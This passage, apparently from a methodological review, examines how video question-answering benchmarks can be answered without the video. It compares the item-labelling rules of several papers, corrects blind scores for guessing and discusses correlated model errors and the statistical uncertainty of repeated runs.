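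On EgoSchema, the best rule scored 29.7%, well above chance (20%) but well below the model's blind score (47.6%). On Perception Test, the rule scored 35.7% and the model 37.8%, so crude patterns in the wording could account for about two-thirds of the model's small advantage over chance. That doesn't show that the model used those patterns, since it might have got different items right for better reasons.

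#### Letters and positions

A model could score above chance without the video if it favors a letter, such as "B", that is correct more often than the others. To test for this, Piercy and colleagues showed Gemini 3.6 Flash the video but hid the question and the options, and asked for a single letter. Its scores were within 0.6 points of chance on five benchmarks and 2.5 points below chance on Perception Test, so a preference for certain letters doesn't explain its scores without the video.

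Piercy and colleagues also describe this as evidence that removing the question eliminates most of the blind advantage. But the options were missing too, so the test can't show whether the advantage came from the question, the options or both together. The ExAct result shows that options alone can sometimes be enough to produce a blind advantage.

In two further tests, they shuffled the options or replaced the letters with numbers. Neither change moved the score on any benchmark by more than 1.3 points. Smaller models may be less stable. When Song and colleagues put the options in eight new orders, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy typically varied by about five points between its best and worst order, and the model changed its answer on a median of 37% of items.

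The models in all these shuffling tests had the video, so the results don't show how much option order matters without it. Even a blind version would detect only cues that depend on position. *Moment-Video*, for example, credits a multiple-choice item only if the model picks the correct option in every order tested. This penalises a model that always picks "B", but not one that picks the correct option because it is the only sensible one.

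#### Answers to other items

Some benchmarks repeat questions so often that the answer to one item reveals the answer to another. TimeScope has two items about a girl who gets a cup of coffee, with the same question, six options and answer. They differ only in the video, which lasts an hour in one and three minutes in the other. Song and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up at least half of the questions in 63 benchmarks.

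One of several methods for answering without the video copied the answer to the most similar earlier question. Another gave the language model Qwen3-8B the eight most similar questions with their answers. On UCF101-AD, the second method reached about 85% accuracy, 76 points above chance, even though an ordinary run without the video did no better than guessing.

An ordinary blind test presents each item separately, so it would miss this weakness. A model could still benefit from it if its training data included part of the benchmark or other questions made from the same template. A blind score near chance therefore doesn't guarantee that the answers are unpredictable.

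#### No options at all

If answer options make blind guessing easy, one remedy is to ask for free-form answers instead. Piercy and colleagues did this with the video present. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% on the multiple-choice version of EgoSchema. When it had to write its own answers, one language-model judge accepted 22.6% of them and another 30.2%.

It isn't clear from this sharp drop how much the model depended on the options. When a separate language model matched each free answer to the closest option, 73.9% of the matches were correct. Either the judges were too strict about wording, or the answers were too vague to count as correct but close enough to identify the right option out of five. On LVBench, the same matching procedure gave 67.7%, compared with 84.1% for ordinary multiple choice, so the options seem to have helped more there.

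To see when answer options help, Piercy and colleagues also had three AI agents search each video without the options, then revealed them only for the final choice. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than when the agents had the options from the start. The options therefore mostly helped these agents choose an answer after the search, rather than decide where to look.

A free-answer test without the video is missing. It would show how much a model can infer without a list of options. The 2016 fill-in-the-blank test based on film descriptions was of this kind, and its text-only model got about a third of the missing words right. Removing the options therefore makes blind answering harder, but not impossible.

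### Two kinds of question in one benchmark

With a black screen in place of MVBench's videos, Lee found 86% accuracy on questions about scene transitions but only 28% on questions about changes of state. This comparison shows how one suspected cue can be ruled out as the main explanation.

An uneven answer key probably doesn't explain the 86% blind accuracy on the scene-transition items. The correct answer was A for 36% of these items and each of the other letters for between 20% and 22%, so always choosing A would score only 36%. The state-change items had a more uneven key, with A correct 44% of the time, yet blind accuracy on them was much lower. If models were exploiting uneven keys, the state-change items should have been easier. A general habit of guessing certain letters should also have helped on both kinds of item.

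Lee attributes the difference to the meaning of the text. The scene-transition questions name the event they ask about, whereas one has to see a change of state to know what it was. This is plausible, but the comparison only rules out letter patterns as the main cause. The wrong options could also be less believable in the scene-transition items, or the models could have seen more of those items in training. Running both sets with only the options would help to decide between these explanations.

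The samples are also small. Lee used 462 MVBench items of nine types, or about 51 per type if they were evenly divided. Samples of that size are enough to take a difference of 58 points seriously, but the percentages could easily be off by ten points.

### Did the model work it out or remember it?

Asked where the oil is poured, a model might choose the wok because that is the most sensible place to pour it, or because it saw that exact question and answer during training. A test without the video counts the answer as correct in both cases. Companies such as Google and Anthropic don't publish their full training data, so outsiders can't check directly whether it contains the questions.

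Most of the tests above also can't distinguish memorisation from the use of patterns in the benchmark. A model that recognises a set of options from training could do well without the question. Shuffling the options would lower the score of a model that had memorised only the letter of the answer, but not one that remembered its text. Language models without vision can memorise benchmark questions too, because the questions are text. The fixed rules about word overlap and length are an exception, because they can't memorise anything, so the few points they gain must come from patterns in the benchmark itself.

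Song and colleagues looked for indirect signs of memorisation by searching Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for exact copies of the benchmark questions. They found none of the questions from VAU-Bench, which had the largest blind advantage, but all of those they had sampled from ReactHuman, where the blind score was two points below chance. Finding a question in Dolma doesn't show that its answer was there too, and failing to find it doesn't show that it was missing from Claude's or Gemini's training data.

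They also measured how predictable each benchmark's questions were to another language model, Qwen2.5-7B. More predictable questions tended to go with higher blind scores, but the relationship was modest (a rank correlation of −0.38 between how unpredictable the questions were and the blind advantage). Questions could be predictable because the model had memorised them or because they were ordinary questions with obvious answers.

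Piercy and colleagues provide a more direct clue about memorisation, although they didn't present their work as a test of it. Their annotators rechecked LVBench and found that the published answer needed correction on 313 of 1,530 usable items. A model that had memorised the published answers should lose points when its blind answers are marked against the corrected ones. Instead, Gemini 3.6 Flash's blind accuracy rose slightly, from 40.65% to 41.76%, a net gain of about 17 items.

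This counts against the idea that the model had memorised many of the wrong answers. The test is imperfect because 219 of the corrections rewrote the text of an option, which may have left the letter of the correct answer unchanged. The model could also have memorised some of the items whose answers didn't change.

A better test would use new items that were unpublished when the model's training ended. If they matched the old items in kind and quality, clearly lower blind accuracy on the new items would suggest that the model had memorised old ones.

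### How strong does the blind model have to be?

A blind score depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the same text from Video-MMMU without the video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 29.8%, the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 43.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.1%. Testing only Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have missed about half of what Gemini could answer.

Test procedure may also affect blind scores. On NExT-QA, Piercy and colleagues got a blind score of 40.3% with Gemini 3.6 Flash, while Song and colleagues report 59.0%. Song and colleagues used only 300 items, but the resulting sampling error of about six points is too small to explain a 19-point gap. Their blind tests used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and their prompt told the models to guess the most likely answer, whereas Piercy and colleagues kept the prompt they had used with the video. The published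 scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

This matters when benchmark designers use a low blind score to argue that their questions need the video. *SuperMemory-VQA* (Alam, Siam and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 4,853 four-option questions about everyday activities that people recorded with smart glasses. Suppose that a model with 8 billion parameters scored 23.8% without the recordings, just under the 25% expected from guessing. That score would show only that this small model had failed to use any cues in the text, which could still contain useful ones.

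Small models do poorly on this benchmark even with relevant frames and transcripts. In a system that retrieves these, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 41.8% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.0%. Gemini models drafted and checked the questions before people reviewed them. If questions written by language models do contain cues, a stronger model might be able to use some that an 8-billion-parameter model can't.

One of the four answer options is always "unanswerable", and for some questions it is correct. A model that always chose it would therefore score some points, but its score wouldn't show how many of the other questions it could have guessed.

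## How are items sorted into those that need the video and those that do not?

A blind run shows which items a model got right without the video. Researchers use at least five rules to turn these results into labels for which items need the video. The rules differ in how many models they use and how many attempts each model gets. Some rules also test whether an item needs the whole video or only part of its content.

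An item's label can depend on the rule used. Suppose a clip shows a mechanic taking a wheel off a car and then inspecting the brake pads. The question is "What does the mechanic do after removing the wheel?", and the options are "inspects the brake pads", "fits a new tyre", "washes the windscreen" and "locks the car". The last two are unlikely, but the text gives no way to choose between the brake pads and the tyre, so a rule that tests whether the text is enough would label the item as needing the video. A rule that tests whether the frames are needed in order would not, because the clip never shows a new tyre and one frame of the mechanic at the brakes is enough to answer.

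### One blind attempt

Under the simplest rule, one model tries each item once without the video. Items it answers correctly are labeled "text-only answerable", and the rest are labeled "visually grounded". If GPT-5-mini picks the brake pads, for example, the mechanic item counts as text-only answerable, even though the model had to choose between two likely options.

Items can be sorted by whether a model answers them correctly from the text alone. This takes only one short query per item, so it works on very large datasets. Zhang and colleagues used it to sort 263,071 training questions about videos and images. GPT-5-mini missed 181,710 of them (69.1%) when given only the text, and those became the visually grounded set.

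They also found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, missed 85% of that set, and they take this as confirmation that the questions need visual input. This is weak evidence, because a weaker model will usually miss most of what a stronger one misses, whatever the reason. The smaller model also got the other 15% right, so the rule classifies about 27,000 questions as visually grounded even though a model answered them correctly without the video.

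In another check, rotating the answer options left 97% of the results unchanged, which suggests that option order matters little. But this check used Gemini 3.1 Pro, not GPT-5-mini, the model used to sort the items.

The choice of model matters more. On Video-MME, the blind scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro are 13 points apart, so switching between these models would change the label of at least 350 of the 2,700 items.

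### One blind and one sighted attempt

A model can miss an item blind because it needs the video, or because the item is too hard for the model in any condition. To separate these cases, Lee runs the model once with the real video and once with a black screen, then combines the two results for each item:

| Real video | Black screen | Category | Video-MME | MVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Pure visual | 31% | 28% |
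| Right | Right | Language-prior redundant | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong | Right | Video hurts | 6–7% | 6–7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Hard | 32% | 25% |

The percentages come from 600 Video-MME items and 462 MVBench items. If the Video-MME items were sorted by the blind attempt alone, both the "pure visual" and the "hard" items, 63% in total, would count as visually grounded. The sighted attempt was correct on only about half of those.

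Lee's summary of the Video-MME results misleadingly describes 70% of the items as "answerable regardless of visual input", in contrast to the 31% that are "pure visual". That 70% includes the "hard" items, which the model got wrong in both conditions. The model answered only about 37% of the items correctly with a black screen.

An item's category also depends on which model is tested. Suppose Qwen2-VL-7B gets the mechanic item wrong with a black screen and right with the video, while InternVL2-8B gets it right both times. The item is then "pure visual" for Qwen2-VL-7B and "language-prior redundant" for InternVL2-8B. Such disagreements are common in the real data. Only 10.3% of the Video-MME items, or about 62 of 600, were "pure visual" for all three models that Lee compared.

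### Two models and shuffled frames

Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, require two models to agree, and they also test whether the order of the frames matters. Their procedure, VBenchComp, works as follows:

1. Ask GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the question without the video. If both are right, label the item *LLM-Answerable*.
2. Otherwise, show both models the sampled frames in order, and then in two random orders. If both models are right every time, label the item *Semantic*: it needs visual content but not the sequence.
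3. If either model is right with the ordered frames but wrong after shuffling, label the item *Temporal*.
4. Label everything else *Others*.

Suppose GPT-4o gets the mechanic item right in every condition. Gemini 1.5 Pro gets it wrong without the video, right with the frames in order, and wrong after both shuffles. VBenchComp then labels the item Temporal, although a single frame is enough to answer it.

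This can happen because an item is labeled Semantic only if both models succeed, but it can be labeled Temporal if just one model fails after shuffling. It is also unclear from the description whether that model has to fail on both shuffles or only one.

Feng and colleagues describe Others as items that are too hard for the models, are badly written or need something else, such as sound. Under the rule, the group also includes any item that GPT-4o solves every time it sees the frames and Gemini 1.5 Pro never solves. Such an item may be clearly written and need only the video.

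Applied to seven benchmarks, the procedure gave these results:

| Benchmark | Items | LLM-Answerable (%) | Semantic (%) | Temporal (%) | Others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 1,337 | 27.2 | 23.0 | 17.6 | 32.2 |
| EgoSchema | 500 | 26.6 | 36.4 | 9.0 | 28.0 |
| NExT-QA | 4,996 | 34.8 | 37.6 | 8.7 | 18.8 |
| Video-MME | 2,700 | 31.2 | 30.0 | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| MLVU | 2,174 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 17.6 | 24.2 |
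| LVBench | 1,549 | 9.0 | 20.7 | 22.9 | 47.3 |
| Perception Test | 19,140 | 19.0 | 32.8 | 16.3 | 31.9 |

On every benchmark, fewer than a quarter of the items are Temporal. The share is lowest on NExT-QA, even though it was designed to test causes and sequences of events. LVBench looks the hardest to answer without the video, but nearly half of its items are in Others, and the results give little information about what a model would need to answer those.

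Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend heavily on GPT-4o and Gemini and may reflect those models' biases. Both models are now old, and relabeling with newer ones would probably move some items from Others into the remaining groups.

### Removing part of the video

Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Oasis*, use a broader idea of what it means for an item not to need video. They run six tests, each of which takes something away:

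- **Blind:** the models receive only the question and options.
- **Audio:** a transcript of the speech replaces the video.
- **Narrative:** the video is replaced by eight captions, each describing one segment.
- **Centre frame:** the models see one frame from the middle of the clip.
- **Shuffling:** the models see up to 128 frames in random order.
- **Bag of frames:** image-matching models such as CLIP compare 32 relevant frames with each option, without using their order.

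Lim and colleagues run three models on each test and remove an item as a "shortcut" if all three answer it correctly on any one test. They use two further checks to find faulty items, followed by human review. One check flags items on which five models all give different answers. Taken literally, this rule can never flag an item with only four options.

Suppose two of the three models get the mechanic item right in the blind test, which isn't enough to remove it. Suppose also that one of the eight captions reads "a mechanic inspects the brake pads of a car", and all three models get the item right in the narrative test. Video-Oasis then removes the item, even though it can't be answered without information from the video, which the caption supplied.

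The procedure removed 53.6% of the 24,416 items in 14 benchmarks, leaving 11,332. The abstract rounds this to 54% and describes the removed items as "solvable without visual input or temporal context". A later version of the abstract gives 55%. Because of the "or", the figure covers more than the items that models can answer blind, although it is easy to mistake for that share. For example, one removed item asks for the colour of the wheels on a dog's skateboard. The answer, orange, requires seeing the skateboard but does not depend on the order of the frames.

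An item counts as answerable without the video only if all three models get it right in the blind test, so the lowest of their scores limits the share of such items. On Video-MME, the models scored 43.4%, 38.2% and 43.9% blind, so they can all have been right on at most 38.2% of the items. Video-Oasis removed 75.9% of the benchmark, leaving 650 of 2,700 items, so the blind test can account for at most about half of the removals. Across all 14 benchmarks, the weakest model scored 33.5% blind, so at most about a third of the items can count as answerable without the video.

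Lim and colleagues checked whether the result depended on their choice of models. They repeated the analysis with a partly different set, including language models that can't process images, and found 12,150 shortcuts, with 90% overlap with the original group. This is reassuring, but the two versions shared some models. Both used Eagle2.5 in the centre-frame and shuffling tests, and both used the same three image-matching models.

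#### Stricter and looser filters

Which items a filter removes depends heavily on its details, as two filters published in October 2026 show. *Meta-Video* (Jahagirdar, Kukleva and colleagues, 2026) builds a 1,000-item benchmark from five existing ones. It gives black frames to three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and discards an item if at least two of them answer correctly. The mechanic item, with two correct blind answers out of three, would survive the blind test in Video-Oasis but not this one. Since the models see only black frames, the filter doesn't discard an item just because a caption or a still picture gives the answer.

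To build a pool of hard items from 112 benchmarks, Song and colleagues remove any item that Qwen3-VL-8B can answer from the text, the options or a single frame. They also remove any item that the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B can answer from 32 frames, either shuffled or *in the correct order*. Together these filters removed 76% of the distinct questions.

A model that answers an item correctly from ordered frames may have used the ability the benchmark was meant to test. Removing that item makes the benchmark harder but doesn't show that the item can be answered without the video. The 76% therefore includes both items with shortcuts and items that were merely easy.

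### Five attempts in each condition

A single attempt can succeed by luck, so Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DementiaCare-Bench*, repeat each test. Their benchmark has 2,023 multiple-choice questions about training videos for people who care for someone with dementia. AI models wrote the questions, and GPT-4o then sorted them as follows:

1. Ask the question with no frames, with one frame, with all sampled frames in random order, and with the same frames in the correct order.
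2. Run each condition five times, changing the order of the answer options. A condition passes only if all five answers are right.
3. Label the item by the least visual information that passes. If no frames are needed, it is *LLM-Answerable*. If one frame or the shuffled frames are enough, it is *Semantic*. If only the ordered frames pass, it is *Temporal*.
4. Discard the item if no condition passes.

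Suppose GPT-4o gets the mechanic item right in four of the five blind runs and in all five runs with one frame. The item is then labeled Semantic, which is correct. But if the model had also been right in the fifth blind run, the item would have been labeled LLM-Answerable.

#### What the writers intended

The pipeline assigns each question to a type before testing it, so Sheikholeslami and colleagues could compare what the questions were meant to need with what GPT-4o needed:

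| Label | Intended (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Answerable | 12.4 | 49.8 |
| Semantic | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Temporal | 77.7 | 34.8 |

By these figures, the number of questions that needed ordered frames was less than half what the design intended. Sheikholeslami and colleagues suggest this is because the models wrote the questions from a written record of each clip, and such questions can often be answered from text. One question is how to encourage someone to take medication "without using physical force or arguing". A model can answer it from general knowledge about care, and the wording rules out two bad approaches.

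The 34.8% figure has problems, however. The three measured shares add up to 100.5%, which is too much for rounding to explain. The accuracy scores also suggest a lower Temporal share. GPT-4o scored about 83% on both the LLM-Answerable and the Semantic items, 61.8% on the Temporal items, and 78.8% overall. If these are ordinary averages over the same items, only about 20% of the items can be Temporal, and the gap between intention and measurement is even larger than reported.

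The discarded items could have the opposite effect. If GPT-4o couldn't reliably follow a sequence of events, it would have failed questions that depended on one, and those questions aren't in the benchmark. The measured share covers only the questions GPT-4o could solve, so the share among all the questions originally written may have been higher.

#### How strict is five out of five?

DementiaCare-Bench also allows a direct comparison between one attempt and five, because GPT-4o was later tested on the finished benchmark without any frames and scored 80.1%. Under the single-attempt rule, 80.1% of the items would therefore count as answerable from text alone, compared with 49.8% under the five-attempt rule for the same model and items. The gap would still be large even if the published shares were off by 15 points.

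Lucky guesses probably explain some of this gap, but the five-attempt rule also excludes items that the model usually gets right. If the model has an 80% chance of answering an item correctly and the runs are independent, it will get all five attempts right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The other two-thirds of such items can't be LLM-Answerable, and those that pass with frames are labeled as needing visual information, although the model can usually answer them without any.

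### The rules side by side

The mechanic item has now been text-only answerable, pure visual, Temporal, a shortcut and Semantic. The table shows the choices behind these labels.

| Rule | Models | Attempts per item | What counts as passing | Items nobody solves | Reported shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blind attempt | Any one model | 1 | A right answer | Visually grounded | Video-MME with GPT-5: 48.2% text-only answerable |
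| Blind and sighted attempts | Any one model | 2 | No single pass mark; the two results are combined | Hard | Video-MME: 31% pure visual, 30% redundant, 6–7% video hurts, 32% hard |
| VBenchComp | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Up to 4 per model | Both right for LLM-Answerable and Semantic; one model failing after shuffling for Temporal | Others | Video-MME: 31.15% LLM-Answerable, 30.0% Semantic, 13.7% Temporal, 25.1% Others |
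| Video-Oasis | Three per test | 1 per model on each of up to 6 tests | All three right on any test | Kept, unless a later check removes them | 14 benchmarks: 53.6% removed |
| DementiaCare-Bench | GPT-4o | 5 in each of 4 conditions | All five right | Discarded | Own items: 49.8% LLM-Answerable, 15.9% Semantic, 34.8% Temporal |

How a method treats unsolved items affects what its labels mean. A method that sorts items after one blind attempt can label an item "visually grounded" when its answer key is wrong, because no model is likely to match the key. VBenchComp would usually put that item in Others, and the DementiaCare-Bench rule would discard it.

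On Video-MME, the single-attempt rule with GPT-5 marks 48.2% of items (about 1,300) as answerable from text alone. VBenchComp, which requires two models to answer correctly, marks 31.15% (841 items).

Most of the gap comes from the requirement that Gemini 1.5 Pro also be right. GPT-5 being a newer model explains little of it, because GPT-4o scored 47.0% in the same test by Zhang and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues report that it scored up to 50% in theirs.

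If GPT-4o also scored about 47% in VBenchComp's blind run, it correctly answered roughly 430 items that Gemini 1.5 Pro missed. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, which VBenchComp is right to exclude. Others may depend on facts that only GPT-4o can supply, which would make them answerable from text even though VBenchComp doesn't label them that way. Refusals may also have lowered VBenchComp's figure, since it leaves an item out of the LLM-Answerable group if either model refuses to answer, however obvious the answer is.

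## How many items are sorted wrongly by lucky guesses?

About a third of the Video-MME items that GPT-5 answers correctly without the video are probably lucky guesses. A rule based on one blind attempt mislabels all of these lucky guesses as answerable from text. Rules that use several models or attempts mislabel fewer, but how many fewer depends on whether a model that guesses right once will make the same guess again.

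### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model can work out the answers to a share k of the items from the text and picks at random on the rest. If c is the chance level, its blind accuracy b is:

b = k + (1 − k)c

Solving for k gives:

k = (b − c) / (1 − c)

This is an old formula from educational testing. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), an analysis of scoring schemes for multiple-choice tests, cites it as "formula scoring" or "correction for guessing".

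GPT-5's blind accuracy on Video-MME was 48.2%, so k = (0.482 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 31%. On the full 2,700 items, that means GPT-5 could work out about 835 answers and had to guess the other 1,865. About 466 of those guesses would be right, which is 36% of its 1,301 correct answers. The formula can't identify which correct answers were lucky guesses.

The papers don't report the last two columns of this table, which come from applying the formula to their scores.

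| Model and benchmark | Chance (%) | Blind accuracy (%) | Worked out from text (%) | Lucky share of correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Video-MME (600 items) | 25.0 | 33.3 | 11 | 67 |
| GPT-5, Video-MME | 25.0 | 48.2 | 31 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Video-MME | 25.0 | 58.2 | 44 | 24 |
| GPT-5, Video-MMMU | 9.8 | 41.0 | 35 | 16 |

The first row uses Lee's black-screen score, and the others use scores from Zhang and colleagues. When a weak model answers without the video, most of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are less common when questions have more answer options.

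If items have different numbers of options, one can apply the correction to each item before averaging. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark about audiovisual art, does this. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer scores −1/3 on a four-option item and −1 on a two-option item, so random guessing scores zero on average for both.

### When the model can rule out some options

The formula assumes that a model either identifies the answer or guesses at random among all the options, but a model can often eliminate an option or two. On the item about the mechanic, two of the four options are implausible, so a guess between the other two is right half the time.

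If GPT-5 could eliminate one wrong option on every item it had to guess, it would guess right a third of the time. With the same 48.2% score, it would have worked out the answers to only 22% of the items, and 54% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

A tempting wrong option has the opposite effect. If only 15% of guesses succeeded, GPT-5 would have worked out 39% of the answers, and the lucky share would fall to 19%. The true lucky share could therefore be higher or lower than the estimated 36%.

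Elimination raises the score without making an item answerable from text: the mechanic item still requires the video.

### What guessing does to each rule

The next table gives the probability that an item gets a particular label if every model guesses at random in every condition. These probabilities are calculated, not measured, and assume that all attempts are independent. They also assume four options per item, except for the Video-Oasis figure, which uses that collection's average chance level of 25.63%.

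| Rule | Label | Probability from guessing alone |
|---|---|---|
| One blind attempt | Text-only answerable | 25% |
| One blind and one sighted attempt | Pure visual | 19% |
| Meta-Video, two of three models right | Discarded | 16% |
| VBenchComp, both models right | LLM-Answerable | 6% |
| VBenchComp, wrong after shuffling | Temporal | 25–39% |
| Video-Oasis, three models right on any test | Shortcut | 10% |
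| DementiaCare-Bench, five of five right | LLM-Answerable | 0.1% |

Luck affects the labels for visual items too. In Lee's scheme, a model that guesses both times is as likely to be right only with the video as only without it. Lee found that 6–7% of Video-MME items were answered correctly only with the black screen. If all of those were lucky guesses, a similar number of the "pure visual" items would be too, about a fifth of that group. The true number may be lower, because real frames sometimes mislead a model.

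#### VBenchComp's Temporal label

An item can be labeled Temporal by luck if a model guesses right with the frames in order and wrong on both shuffled versions. The probability of this is 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4, or 14%. Feng and colleagues need only one of their two models to show this pattern, which raises the probability to 26% for a guessed item that has passed the blind step. If a model needs to fail only one of the two shuffles, the probability is 41%. The table's figures are slightly lower because they also count the guessed items that the blind step removes.

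By this reckoning, guessing alone would produce between 35 and 71 Temporal items for every 100 in Others. The actual numbers are 55 on Video-MME and 48 on LVBench, both of which have four options per item. The published counts therefore can't rule out luck as a major source of Temporal labels. They don't show that the labels are wrong either, because items that really depend on the order of events could produce the same ratio. Repeating the ordered condition would help tell the two apart, since a model that used the order should usually succeed again.

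#### Video-Oasis at one, two and three correct models

With three models on each of six tests, Lim and colleagues give every item up to 18 chances to be answered correctly. Besides the results for their usual three-model requirement, they report what happens under looser ones:

| Models that must be right on the same test | Reported share flagged (%) | Share flagged by guessing alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
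| At least one | 92.7 | 99 |
| At least two | 81 | 66 |
| All three | 55 | 10 |

The reported shares are averages over four groups of benchmarks. Lim and colleagues interpret the first as showing that 92.7% of existing tasks are "solvable". This figure is not evidence that the items contain shortcuts, because models that guessed every answer independently would flag about 99% of the items, or about 98% after allowing for each benchmark's chance level and for the audio tests that couldn't be run.

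The three-model result is much stronger, since guessing accounts for only 10% of it. In the blind test alone, all three models were right on 2,751 of the 24,416 items, or 11%. Correcting each model's blind accuracy for guessing gives a similar figure, between 11% and 14%. The two methods could have similar errors, but both put the share of items answerable from text far below the raw blind scores of 34–36%.

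### Why guesses repeat

If models guessed independently, Video-Oasis should have flagged more items at the one-model level than it did. Some items must therefore get wrong answers repeatedly, and there is evidence of this within one model and across models.

#### The same model asked again

Piercy and colleagues used a different random seed (the starting value for the model's random choices) for each of their five no-video runs. If Gemini 3.6 Flash had made a fresh random guess on every item it couldn't work out, the standard deviation of its scores across runs would have been about √((1 − k)c(1 − c)/n), where n is the number of items.

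| Benchmark | Observed standard deviation (points) | Expected from fresh guesses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| EgoSchema | 0.89 | 1.45 |
| LVBench | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| QBench-Video | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| Perception Test | 1.20 | 2.08 |
| Video-MME v2 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but all six standard deviations are below the expected value. Six values this low would be very unlikely if the model guessed independently in each run (p < 0.005), so it evidently repeats many of its guesses.

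Repeated attempts offer less protection against lucky guesses when a model gives the same answer each time. Suppose a model without the video always picks "blue" when asked for the colour of a bowl. If blue is correct, the model passes all five attempts. For guesses that never change, the five-attempt rule's error rate is therefore 25%, rather than the 0.1% expected if the guesses were independent.

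Sheikholeslami and colleagues reorder the options between attempts, which catches a model that always chooses "B" but not one that always chooses "blue". When Zhang and colleagues rotated the options for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97% of the results agreed. If a model guessed afresh in each of two orders on four-option items, one guess would be right and the other wrong 37.5% of the time, so 3% disagreement means that at most about 8% of the items can have involved fresh guesses. On the other items, the model either knew the answer or had a stable preference for an option's content, and rotating the options doesn't show which.

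Reducing the model's randomness makes this problem worse. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and each of the other three about 23%. At normal randomness, it would get five out of five right only 0.2% of the time. If it must always choose the most likely option, it will get all five right every time. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the randomness setting just to get steadier scores, and recommends reading the probability of the correct option directly where the model makes it available. When sorting items, this would show that the model gave the correct option only a 30% probability, even though all five answers were right.

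#### Different models asked the same question

Most research on shared errors uses text-only tests, but it is relevant here because a blind run is also a text-only test. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that models' wrong answers were systematically correlated, enough to group the models by their mistakes.

When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially more agreement than that, especially between accurate models and between models from the same developer. One pair chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions both missed. Only one of the two could process images, but their language models were related.

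The blind test in Video-Oasis has this problem. It uses Eagle2.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Lim and colleagues state that the first two share a base language model, and the third comes from the same developer as the second. Three correct answers from these models are therefore weaker evidence than three from unrelated models.

Even unrelated models can choose the same wrong answer. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

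Shared preferences among models can distort the labels in both directions. If every model prefers a wrong option, an item can seem to need the video even though the text settles the answer. An item can also seem answerable from text because every model prefers the correct option for no good reason, and adding similar models then only makes the wrong label seem more certain.

### How strict should a repeated test be?

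Relaxing the five-out-of-five standard slightly has a large effect. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) sets out the general calculation for getting at least a given number of attempts right. For five independent attempts at a four-option item, it gives:

| Required | Random guesser passes | Model with an 80% chance per attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
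| 5 of 5 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.6% | 74% |

Allowing one mistake would let through a few more lucky guesses but recover many items that the model can usually answer from text. Stable preferences would remain a problem with or without that allowance.

### How certain is the overall score?

Repeating a run also helps measure part of the random error in a benchmark's blind accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates *prediction noise*, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which arises because the benchmark contains just one of many possible sets of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise.

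On EgoSchema, with 500 items and a blind accuracy of 47.6%, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 2.2 points, much larger than the standard deviation of 0.89 points between seeds. Differences between seeds account for about 16% of the total variance, so even unlimited repeats would lower the standard error only to about 2.0 points. The value of repeats depends heavily on the test. In Miller's example with evenly spread question difficulty, they could remove up to two-thirds of the variance.

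#### Several questions about one clip

The usual standard error assumes that items are independent, but Video-MME has three questions per clip and LVBench has about 15. A model that recognises a film from the wording of one question may also do well on the other questions about it.

Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, rose from 0.44 to 1.34 when questions about the same passage were no longer treated as independent. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

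If the items are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of Video-MME items that GPT-5 works out from text is 28% to 33%. If its three answers for each clip were always right or wrong together, the interval would be 27% to 35%. Both intervals assume that the model of guessing is correct, and an error in that model could change the estimate more.

To account for questions being grouped by video, Piercy and colleagues draw videos at random with replacement, keep all the questions about each one, recalculate the score and repeat this 10,000 times. Drawing questions individually would make the results look more certain than they are. For LVBench, they estimate a visual gap of 43.7 points, with a 95% interval from 41.3 to 46.2.

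#### Comparing the same items

The visual gap compares two scores on the same items, so its standard error should be computed from the item-by-item differences. Some items are easy in both conditions and some are hard in both, and pairing removes this shared variation. With Lee's Video-MME percentages, the standard error of the gap is about 2.3 points with pairing and 2.8 if the two scores are treated as separate samples.

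McNemar's test, which Lee uses to compare models, counts only the items whose results differ. The invented ten-item example had four gains and one loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5% of the time, so the 30-point gap could easily be due to chance. Lee's percentages correspond to roughly 186 gains and 39 losses among 600 items, which chance can't plausibly explain.

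Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger part of the error in paired comparisons between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the analysis and averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference from 11 points to between two and four.

### Which repetitions help?

Each kind of repetition addresses a different error:

| Procedure | Error it reduces | Error that remains |
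|---|---|---|
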